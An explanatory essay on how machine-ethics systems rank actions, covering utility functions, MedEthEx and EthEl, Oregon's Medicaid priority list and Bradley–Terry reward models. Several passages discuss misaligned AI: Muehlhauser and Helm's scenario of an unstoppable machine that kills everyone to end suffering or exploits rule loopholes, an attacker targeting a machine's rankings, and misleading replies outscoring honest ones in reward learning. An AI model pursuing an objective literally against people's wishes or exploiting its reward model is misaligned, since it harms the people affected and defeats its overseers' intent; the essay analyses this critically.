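# Total Orderings of Actions in Machine Ethics and Their Fit with Human Moral Intuitions

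## What does it mean for a machine to rank every action from best to worst?

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines that behave ethically. Anderson and Anderson, in their 2011 essay collection *Machine Ethics*, describe its aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, so that the machines can act responsibly through their own decisions. A cash machine falls outside this aim because its designers built it not to cheat customers, and it does no ethical reasoning itself. The philosopher James Moor calls it an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, represents the situation and the available actions, assesses those actions by some ethical theory and calculates the best one, roughly as a chess program picks a move.

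Chess programs pick moves by scoring them. A machine that scores actions in the same way thereby puts all of them in one line from best to worst, possibly with ties. Such a line is a total ordering, or in plain words a ranking. The worry is that the line may run in an order that people find wrong. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, imagine an attacker who knows how people judge, and who looks for cases where a machine's scores produce a "total ordering of samples" that most people would call unethical. (A sample is one item that the machine scores.)

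### Actions, outcomes and descriptions

Ethical theories differ in what they judge. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, distinguish three cases: virtue ethics judges the agent, deontological (duty-based) ethics the action, and consequentialist ethics the outcome. A scoring rule for a machine has to take one or more of these as its input. Let $s$ be the state of the world before an action, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state afterwards. A rule of the form $U(s')$ scores the outcome alone. If a patient dies of an illness, or dies because a nurse withheld the drug, and the two end states look alike, $U(s')$ gives both the same score. A rule of the form $U(s, a, s')$ can score them differently because it takes the whole transition as input. Aliman and Kester favour this wider form and add a label for the person doing the judging. For any one judge, the rule still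 gives each transition a single number, so it still produces a ranking, but of transitions, which are a larger set than outcomes.

Many current systems rank written descriptions of events. Some use language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained language models to read a short scenario and rate with a single number how pleasant it would be for the person in it. For example, eating an apple that turned out sour should score higher than eating a laundry pod that turned out sour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to compare them in pairs. Such methods treat each description as a separate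 option, so they may rank two descriptions of the same event differently.

### When comparisons add up to a ranking

Comparisons between pairs form a total ordering if they satisfy completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives as the basic axioms of preference. Completeness requires that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Together they exclude cycles, such as judging A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. A partial ordering also has no cycles but leaves some pairs uncompared.

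The terms for such rankings vary slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists "total preorder" and "weak ordering" as names for a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties, while mathematicians tend to keep "total order" for rankings in which no two different options tie. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses "total ordering" for rankings in which, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. This looser sense is useful for machines because two actions can easily get the same score.

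It is not obvious that anyone's values are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a reasonable person might have no answer when asked whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. But it also notes that if "preferring" means no more than "choosing", preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. A forced-choice question treats preference this way, making the respondent pick one of two options without allowing "equal" or "cannot say". Mazeika and colleagues used such questions, telling each model to respond with only "A" or "B". To learn more than a single pick could show, they asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each one won. An even split suggests that the model has no preference, but it can't show whether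 the two options are equally good or hard to compare.

Transitivity is much harder to satisfy by chance. Four options make six pairs, so someone who must choose one option from each pair can give 64 patterns of answers, of which 24 are rankings. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a ranking three times in eight. With ten options, the chance falls to about one in ten million.

### From scores to rankings and back

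A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Every utility function yields a total ordering. The ordering is complete because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers.

This argument applies whatever the designers intended. Eckersley gives the example of a system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Its builders may think of the output as a priority score, but the score implicitly trades some patients' length and quality of life against others' for every possible pair of patients, including pairs that nobody considered. A neural network that outputs one number per option also ranks the options, even if it learned the scores from human feedback.

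A ranking can also be turned into numbers, at least when there are finitely many options. Suppose a rescue boat has time to reach only one of four roofs before a river rises. Three people are on the north roof, a man is on the east, a woman is on the west, and a dog is on the south. The boat's designers judge north best, east and west equally good, and south worst. To turn this ranking into numbers, they can give each roof one point for every roof it is at least as good as, including itself.

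| Roof | On the roof | At least as good as | Score by counting | Another score with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | three people | north, east, west, south | 4 | 10 |
| East | a man | east, west, south | 3 | 3 |
| West | a woman | east, west, south | 3 | 3 |
| South | a dog | south | 1 | 1 |

We can number the options in any finite total ordering by counting, for each one, how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. These counts preserve the ranking. Suppose A is at least as good as B. By transitivity, A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better than B, its count is higher by at least one, because A's count includes A and B's does not. If A and B are equally good, their counts are equal. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases.

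The same example shows two ways that preferences can fail to match any set of scores. If the designers preferred north to east, east to south and south to north, the three scores would have to satisfy $u(N) > u(E) > u(S) > u(N)$, which is impossible. If they declined to compare the man with the woman, assigning scores would still rank one above the other or make them equal, because any two numbers can be compared.

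A computer stores only finitely many values, so any complete and transitive ranking it uses can be reproduced by assigning each action a single number. This is not always possible with continuous values. Take a rule that compares two plans by their risk to life and looks at cost only when the risks are exactly equal. If risk and cost can each take any value on a continuous scale, the rule is complete and transitive, but no assignment of single numbers reproduces its ranking. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classic example of this sort in 1954.

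*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues for utility functions on the grounds that they can represent any ethical system whose preferences among possible human histories are complete and transitive. This includes systems of rules, because a programmer can lower a history's score according to the number and severity of the rules the machine breaks in it. A utility function in this sense need not involve happiness or utilitarianism. The argument depends on whether the ethical system actually compares every pair of histories and avoids cycles in its preferences.

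### Order and size

In the table, the counting score puts the man two points above the dog and the three people one point above the man. The first difference is twice the second because of how the score is counted, not because anyone judged it to be twice as big. The last column has the same order but quite different gaps. A boat that just goes to the best roof it can reach could use either column.

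It is often clear which of two options is better but hard to say by how much. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) gives the example of an apple and a trip to Hawaii. The trip is clearly worth more, but it is hard to say how many apples it is worth.

The size matters when there is risk. Suppose the boat can reach the east roof for certain, or can take a channel that is equally likely to carry it to the north roof or the south roof. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability. With the counting scores, the channel is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 2.5$ and the east roof is worth 3, so the boat goes east. With the scores in the last column, the channel is worth 5.5 and the boat takes it, even though the ranking of the roofs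 is the same.

A standard way to measure how much better one roof is than another is to compare gambles, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method finds what chance of reaching the north roof, with the south roof as the alternative, would be exactly as good as reaching the east roof for certain. If that chance is three quarters, the east roof sits three quarters of the way up a scale from south to north. Only the scale's zero point and unit are then arbitrary. This extra information comes from ranking gambles over roofs as well as the roofs themselves, and the method works only if people's answers about gambles are orderly.

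The size of the scores also matters when quantities vary. Suppose a program gives a roof three points for each person on it and one point for each dog. It ranks the four roofs as the designers did, but it also sends the boat to four dogs before one person. At 300 points per person, it still ranks the four roofs the same way, but it takes 301 dogs to outrank one person. A ranking's exchange rate is the number of units of one good that it treats as worth one unit of another, and a few sensible-looking comparisons may leave that rate almost entirely undetermined.

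Aliman and Kester give a larger case: one policy leads to about 10 billion people with very good lives, and another to about 10,000 billion people with barely acceptable lives. They write that most people would rank the smaller, happier population first. A rule that multiplies the number of people by their welfare produces the same ranking only if a very good life scores more than 1,000 times as high as a barely acceptable one.

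### Why engineers want one number

Eckersley describes utility functions and their relatives (reward, loss and objective functions) as a central tool in most machine learning systems. They are central mainly because a number can serve as a target. Training a network means adjusting it step by step to raise or lower a number, and planning means searching for the action with the highest number. Both require a definite answer to whether one result is better than another.

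The other attraction is that a complete ranking never leaves the machine unable to choose. A partial ordering may not rank two of the machine's options against each other, and then the machine needs a further rule, such as asking a person. Cyclic preferences are a worse problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. A dealer can keep trading the same three stamps with the collector until the collector's money runs out. A machine with cyclic preferences could be exploited in the same way, though the argument assumes that it would pay for every swap regardless of earlier swaps.

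According to Anderson and Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson holds that consistency is crucial for a machine's ethics but completeness, or having an answer for every case, is not, since machines work in limited domains and people can keep them out of controversial ones. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that people want hard guarantees and want some actions to be forbidden, whereas a ranking has a top option even if every option in it is forbidden.

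### What counts as a match

A moral intuition is a judgement about a case or principle that seems right to a person who has not derived it from a theory. People who ask whether a ranking matches human moral intuitions can mean at least three things.

Saying that a machine's ranking fits human moral intuitions may mean that it agrees with the majority, case by case. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their models this way. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them, other workers ranked them again, and the researchers threw out the sets on which people substantially disagreed. A model's accuracy was the share of the remaining pairs that its scores put in the same order as the workers had. High accuracy therefore means that a model agrees with people on questions where people agree with each other. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

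People may also want a ranking to represent the spread of opinion. Suppose 60 people in 100 would send a rescue boat to a child and 40 would send it to two pensioners. A ranking that puts the child first matches the majority but doesn't show that 40 people disagreed. Aliman and Kester hold that a utility function has to model human intuitions and "reflect their variety". A ranking alone can't do that, because it gives only one verdict on each pair of actions. Showing the variety would require a separate ranking for each person, or scores whose gaps represent how divided people are.

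The most demanding standard requires a ranking to satisfy principles that people hold firmly. Eckersley treats such principles as constraints on the ranking. Under one of them, a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second. A single exception among all possible pairs violates this principle, so a ranking could agree with most people in 99 of 100 test cases and violate it in the last one. A ranking could also satisfy the principle in every case and still disagree with most people most of the time, because the principle doesn't apply to most pairs.

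None of these standards determines whether the machine is moral. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this point in criticising the use of data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers had used the answers to infer how much utility people implicitly attach to different kinds of victim. The paper argues that leaving race and ethnicity out of such a model is already an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are "neither culturally accurate nor ethically grounded". In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Cave, Nyrup and colleagues see no reason to expect all philosophers, let alone the wider public, to accept a single account of ethically acceptable behaviour. They suggest as a first approximation that a machine's behaviour should preserve the interests and values of the people it affects,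 but note that these will often conflict.

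## How is a moral ranking built by hand, and how does it go wrong?

To build a moral ranking by hand, someone has to decide what matters morally and how to measure it, then write a rule that turns the measurements into an order. The simplest rule is to add up the measurements for each action and rank the actions by their totals.

### Adding up pleasure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program that does this. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that brings the most pleasure, minus displeasure, to everyone it affects. For each action and each person, the program needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (for example, from −2 to 2), its duration (for example, in days) and its probability. It multiplies these three figures and adds up the results:

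$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{\text{people}} \text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability}$$

The program picks the action with the highest total. Since every action gets a number, this is a total ordering.

The multiplication fixes how the factors trade off, so there are no separate weights to set. One day at −2 counts as much as two days at −1, or as one day at −1 for two people. If users can enter only whole numbers, a day of agony counts for no more than two days of mild annoyance.

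In an invented example, thirty residents of a care home would enjoy hearing another resident's private diary read aloud at dinner. Each listener would certainly get pleasure of intensity 1 for one day, and the diary's owner would certainly get displeasure of intensity −2 for ten days. Reading the diary scores 30 − 20 = 10 and leaving it shut scores 0, so the program ranks reading it first. With nineteen listeners, reading it would score −1, and the program would rank leaving it shut first.

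The Andersons knew that utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person to benefit others. They still considered it a good starting point, because a machine would make fewer arithmetic mistakes than a person, would be impartial and could consider more of the available actions. These advantages do not help the diary's owner, because the arithmetic in that example is already correct and impartial.

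Goldsmith and Burton (2017), in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, point out that anyone who models a decision this way must first decide whose utility matters and how much weight to give each person's needs. In the care home, counting the listeners' amusement at all is one of these moral choices.

### Comparing duties

The Andersons preferred a theory with several prima facie duties, following the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. But Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger when two conflict.

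Their program MedEthEx handles one such conflict. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. Each action gets a score from −2 (a severe violation) to 2 (full satisfaction) for each duty. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and checks whether the differences reach certain minimums.

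The minimums came from verdicts on cases. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases in which the first of the two actions is the better one. The Andersons gave a learning program four of them, with what they took to be the consensus answers among medical ethicists, and the same four reversed as counterexamples. The rule it found gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under the rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or would severely fail to promote the patient's welfare. That is an impressive result from four examples, but all 18 cases are versions of one dilemma.

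A second program, EthEl, used the same rule to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to tell a doctor or other overseer about a refusal. The overseer entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and the same for the lost benefit. As the hours passed, the violation of duty grew until the rule favoured a reminder.

Both programs compare two actions at a time, so neither needs a total ordering. With a third action, a rule of this type may not produce one. Take three responses to a refused drug, again with invented figures:

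| Response | Avoiding harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the drug in food | 2 | −2 |
| Argue with the patient | 1 | 0 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 2 |

Suppose one action beats another if it is at least one point better on harm and at most two points worse on autonomy, or if it is at least three points better on autonomy. Hiding the drug then beats arguing, and arguing beats accepting. Yet accepting beats hiding, because it is four points better on autonomy. Each comparison looks sensible, but together they form a cycle.

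A designer can rule out cycles by multiplying each column by a weight and adding the results for each action, but then has to pick the weights. If harm counts three times as much as autonomy, the order is hide, argue, accept. If it counts twice as much, all three actions tie, and at one and a half times as much, the order is reversed. Nothing in the table favours one of these weights over another.

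### Oregon's formula

The best documented case of the public rejecting a computed ranking of this kind did not involve an intelligent machine. It began in 1987, when Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Legislators meant to spend the money on prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for it.

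John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the Oregon senate, wanted a better way to decide what to cut. In 1989 he steered a law through the legislature that would give Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line but limit what it paid for (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). A commission of eleven people would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would draw a line across the list where the money ran out.

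The commission's first attempt used a formula. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, explained it in a 1992 evaluation that Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces. Each treatment for each condition got the score

$$\frac{C}{NB \times D}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the treatment, $NB$ is its net benefit (how much it improves the patient's quality of life on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health) and $D$ is the number of years the benefit lasts. The bottom of the fraction is a number of quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years in a state that people value at one half. The score is therefore the price of one QALY, and the cheapest treatments went to the top. Standard theory recommends this division because, as Hadorn notes in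 *Oregon Priority-Setting Process*, it gets the most health out of a fixed budget.

One example in the evaluation is surgery for chronic infection of the middle ear. Doctors estimated that 91 children in 100 would be in perfect health five years after surgery, compared with 50 in 100 without it. They made similar estimates for death and for two states of illness. Multiplying each probability by the value of the state and adding the results gives 0.962 with surgery and 0.721 without, so the net benefit is 0.241. The commission assumed the benefit would last 69 years, which gives 16.63 QALYs. At a cost of $1,500, that is about $90 per QALY.

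More than half of that net benefit comes from an estimate that 15 in 100 untreated children would die within five years, which looks very high for an ear infection. The formula also takes a difference that doctors estimated for year five and applies it to all 69 years.

The values of the states came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who imagined having each problem permanently and rated it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). Some of the answers are odd. For example, stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea reduced the value of a year by 0.370, almost as much as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). The commissioners overruled at least one answer when they set the loss from taking prescribed medicine or following a prescribed diet to zero instead of the survey's 0.123.

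### Tooth caps and appendicitis

The draft list came out in May 1990 and ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that dental caps for exposed or nearly exposed tooth pulp ranked about the same as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), both of which can be fatal. (They give the draft 709 pairs, but that is the length of the list that replaced it.) DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that another cheap service, treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. The ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement, and the commission never sent the list to the legislature.

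Suppose treatments are ranked by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In an invented example, a tooth cap costs 40 dollars and gains 0.2 QALYs, while a life-saving operation costs 6,000 dollars and gains 25. The cap ranks higher because it costs 200 dollars per QALY and the operation costs 240. Spending 6,000 dollars would buy either one operation or 150 caps, for a total of 30 QALYs. The formula measures small dental benefits and a saved life in the same unit, so enough caps can outweigh the operation.

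According to Baron and Ubel, David Hadorn argued in 1991 that better data would not have saved the list, because cost-effectiveness leaves out the "rule of rescue", which is people's desire to give priority to treating life-threatening illness even when the same money would produce more health elsewhere. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for the wish to save an identifiable person ahead of people nobody can name. Coby Howard's case fits both senses, since the public knew his name but did not know which of the 1,200 women or their babies would benefit from prenatal care.

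But bad measurement could have produced the same ranking. In the invented example, a cap that gains 0.16 QALYs instead of 0.2 would cost 250 dollars per QALY and rank below the operation. Such an error is easy to make, because people tend to exaggerate minor problems on rating scales. Baron and Ubel describe a study that asked people to rate life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand, where 0 was as bad as death and 100 was perfect health. The average answer was 92, which, taken literally, means that curing thirteen such cysts would do more good than saving a life.

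David Eddy, a physician who also analysed the draft in 1991, blamed both kinds of fault. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his article, he blamed errors in the data, the omission of values such as the rule of rescue, and the misapplication of one of the methods.

### Moving treatments by hand

The commissioners abandoned the formula. For the next list, issued in May 1991, they sorted 709 pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by hand, drawing on public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, they ordered the pairs by net benefit. Then they reviewed the list line by line and moved items that seemed out of place. The legislature funded the first 587 items.

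In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve this second list. In a letter that Terdal reproduces, the Department of Health and Human Services said there was considerable evidence that the list rested on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. Its lawyers cited research showing that people without a disability underrate the quality of life of those who have it. The commission's own survey showed the same pattern. The department also objected to where the list placed particular treatments. A liver transplant for cirrhosis was on line 366, in the funded part of the list, unless alcohol had caused the cirrhosis, in which case it was on line 690.

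The objection follows from how QALYs work. In the Oregon survey, using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control took 0.373 off the value of a year. Saving the life of someone who will go on using a wheelchair therefore gains 0.627 QALYs a year, while the same treatment for someone else gains 1. A treatment that gets someone out of a wheelchair also gains 0.373 QALYs a year because of this figure. The gain from saving a wheelchair user's life and the gain from ending the need for a wheelchair add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, reports that Robert Kaplan, who developed the quality-of-life scale, objected to removing the scale because a list without it undervalues treatments that improve a disabled person's condition but don't cure it.

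It is less clear how much the survey affected the final order. Oregon found in its own analysis that replacing the survey values with a constant would move more than 120 of 709 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. But when the commission dropped the survey and built a third list by a different method, Bodenheimer reports, 85 percent of items stayed in almost the same place. Federal officials approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994.

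By 1997 people rarely complained about the list, partly because the legislature had set the cut-off so low that most treatments below it did little good. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites an estimate that the list saved the state only about 2 percent.

In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, which multiplies a weight for the category by ratings of the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care. Maternity care has a weight of 100, the treatment of fatal conditions 40 and the treatment of nonfatal ones 20. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, commissioners then had to move fewer than 5 percent of the lines by hand, compared with over 70 percent under the previous method. Their judgement may just enter earlier now, since they also chose the category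 weights. The argument over QALYs has continued. In 2024 Terdal, an advocate for health consumers, thanked Oregon legislators for supporting a bill to ban the use of QALYs in the list.

### Carrying a theory out to the letter

Oregon's commissioners could read their list and discard it before it affected any patients. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm ask what would happen if a machine that nobody could stop maximised whatever is good according to a moral theory. Their machine has enormous power to reshape the world and follows its instructions literally, with no common sense to fill in what the programmers left out.

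They argue that a machine built to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with simple digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. One built to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one built to satisfy desires could alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. In their view, giving the machine rules instead of a quantity to maximise doesn't solve the problem, because rules conflict and leave gaps, and a powerful machine could find loopholes that the people who wrote the rules never imagined. They conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that no moral theory proposed so far captures them well enough to hand over to such a machine.

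This argument rests on examples, so it can't show that every possible theory would fail. It also depends on the machine having a vast range of options. EthEl only chooses whether to give a reminder, so no flaw in its duties could lead it to rebuild anyone's brain. But the diary example suggests that a ranking can go wrong even when the machine's power is far from unlimited, if just one option scores well for a reason the designers did not have in mind.

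### Could the intuition be wrong?

Someone who accepts the theory can reply that the ranking is right and people's reaction to it is mistaken. Proofs that certain intuitions cannot all be true give this reply some support, since at least one of those intuitions must then be rejected. Eddy defended Oregon's draft along these lines. Baker summarizes Eddy as arguing that the purpose of a cost-effectiveness analysis is to find out what people don't already know, and that critics of the tooth caps overlooked the cost, since the real choice was between one operation for ectopic pregnancy and 105 capped teeth.

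Baron and Ubel tested whether people overlook cost in this way. They asked volunteers on the web to judge the benefit of 16 treatments, ranging from a bandage for a sprained ankle to a liver transplant. A program divided each person's judgements by the treatments' costs, showed them the resulting list and asked which items were too high or too low. People tended to want the expensive treatments moved up (the average correlation between cost and moving up was about 0.4). They did so even when the list came from their own answers to questions about numbers of people, such as how many lives saved would be as good as giving 100 people hearing aids. The tendency was just as strong in a repeat of the experiment where each line began with the number of patients that a million dollars would treat.

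Baron and Ubel conclude that people looking at a list pay too little attention to cost. They advise against adjusting such lists by hand, and recommend repeating the measurements more carefully if a placing looks wrong. A choice between two road safety programs supports their explanation. The first saves 100 lives for $55 million and the second saves 30 for $12 million. People usually choose the first. But when researchers ask similar people how many lives the first program would have to save to be as attractive as the second, they usually answer with more than 100, which implies that the second is better. The rule of rescue can't easily explain this reversal, because both programs save lives.

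In the experiments with treatments, people's judgements of benefit conflicted with the order they wanted, but the results don't show which of the two is mistaken. Someone who understood the costs perfectly would also move the expensive treatments up if they thought that saving a life should come before a large number of small benefits. Baron and Ubel accept that the rule of rescue may have affected the rankings alongside the neglect of cost.

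The reply is therefore plausible for some of Oregon's placings, where a person might change their mind on learning that the alternative to one operation is 105 capped teeth. It is much weaker against Muehlhauser and Helm's examples. People who object to a machine that ends suffering by killing everyone have not overlooked a tradeoff or misjudged the scale. A committed utilitarian can still call them wrong, but Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion is about what people want, so it would stand even if the utilitarian were right about morality. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If Oregon's commissioners were wrong to override the formula, the state got less health for its money and could change the list two years later. If a machine had already killed everyone to end suffering, nobody could revise its ranking.

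## How is a moral ranking learned from human judgements, and how does it go wrong?

A designer can build a ranking without writing a formula by showing people two options at a time, asking which is better, and having a program look for scores that reproduce the answers. This avoids the arithmetic that put tooth caps level with appendicitis surgery in Oregon, because people can say directly that the surgery matters more. But the scores rank everything the program can score, including options the designer never asked about.

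### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive number $p$, its strength, and assumes that people choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

The odds of A over B are the chance that people choose A divided by the chance that they choose B, which comes to $p_A/p_B$. Odds therefore multiply along a chain:

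$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \frac{p_B}{p_C} = \frac{p_A}{p_C}$$

If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also choose B over C 80% of the time, the model multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1 for A over C, which is a probability of 94%. It makes this prediction even if nobody has compared A with C.

Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, $u = \ln p$. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by $p_A$ gives

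$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}} = \sigma(u_A - u_B)$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. In the example, A scores 2.77, B scores 1.39 and C scores 0. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to all three scores changes nothing.

The formula is an assumption about how people choose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by treating each option's quality as partly random and assuming that people choose whichever option comes out higher. The derivation also needs particular assumptions about the randomness, which people's judgements may not satisfy.

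To find the scores, the program looks for those that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, called the loss. Each choice contributes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})$$

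The loss is 0.69 if the two options have equal scores, 0.05 if the chosen option is three points ahead, and 3.05 if it is three points behind. Each training step raises the chosen option's score and lowers the rejected option's score, with larger changes when the model assigned that choice a lower probability. If 80 out of 100 people choose A over B, and no other comparisons affect the scores, these changes cancel out when the model assigns an 80% probability to choosing A.

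With a handful of options, the program can store one score for each. With all possible sentences it can't, so a neural network reads the text and calculates the score. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their scorer of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios with this loss. Chatbot developers use it to train reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's replies. People compare two replies to the same request, the reward model learns from their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. (Researchers also fit scores to choices that chatbots make, to find out what rankings the chatbots already have.)

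### When no scores fit

Suppose that 80% of people choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, as before, but 60% choose C over A. These majorities form a cycle, so no scores can reproduce all three, but the program will still produce scores.

With 100 answers for each pair, A wins 120 times in total, B 100 times and C 80 times. Training stops when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This happens when A scores 0.27, B scores 0 and C scores −0.27.

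| Comparison | People who chose the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% | 57% |
| B or C | 80% | 57% |
| A or C | 40% | 63% |

The model has turned two large majorities into narrow ones and reversed the third, producing a set of preferences that nobody expressed. If 80% had chosen C over A, all three options would have won equally often, and the model would have given them the same score, even though people had a clear preference in every pair.

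According to Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, scores can fit the percentages exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This is stricter than requiring no cycle in the majorities. If 80% of people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, the majorities rank A above B above C, but the scores can't reproduce the percentages, because the model requires 94% for the last pair. The best fit predicts 73%, 73% and 87%, which preserves the order.

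A model learned from people's choices sometimes ranks the wrong option first. In an example from Xing, about 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C. A beats both of the others, but the model ranks B first because B has more wins in total (128 against 120, with 100 answers per pair). A is the best option in this example, but people choose it by only a narrow margin because its advantages are hard to notice. In the model, a narrow margin means a small difference in value. This could matter a good deal for moral judgements, since a reply that is fluent but subtly misleading may win nearly half its comparisons against an honest one.

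Xing also looked for cycles in real choices, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. Excluding ties and pairs with few votes, the data included 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced them. The excess is statistically significant, but a single score per chatbot still described the votes well. The votes came from many people and covered many requests, which can create cycles even if no individual is inconsistent.

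Single scores do much worse when cycles are common. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four sets of cyclic comparisons, such as one in which honest replies are preferred to truthful ones, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle. Bradley–Terry models, which give each reply a single score, predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices, while a model that gives each reply several numbers predicted all of them. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, this result doesn't show how often people's own preferences are cyclic.

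Scores can also fit people's answers closely and still produce an unethical ranking. The answers may concern something other than morality, or the machine may have to score cases unlike any in its training data. The scores may rank actions that nobody compared. People's answers, or the text the network learned from beforehand, may be biased.

### Learning a stand-in for morality

Hendrycks and colleagues' scorer comes from the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models' knowledge of morality. The researchers used pleasantness as a stand-in for well-being, which depends heavily on pleasure and pain. Workers ranked the scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States.

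Hendrycks and colleagues treated a set of scenarios as uncontested if a majority of the seven workers who re-ranked it agreed with every comparison between neighbours in the ranking. About 23,000 pairs remained. Four votes out of seven could be enough to keep a comparison, but the data recorded only which scenario ranked higher, so a model trained on them can't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one. In the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement keeps the gap between two scores small. If every recorded answer for a pair goes the same way, a larger gap always reduces the loss, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much better people found one scenario than the other.

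The researchers also tested whether models could recognise contested cases. For a companion task on everyday moral judgement, they collected about 1,000 stories that had split voters roughly evenly. Given one contested story and one clear one, the best model was less certain about the contested story 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In 2020 the best model put 82% of the ordinary test pairs in the right order, and 67% of a harder set that the researchers chose because simpler models did badly on it. Those models are now long out of date, but a more accurate model would still predict only pleasantness.

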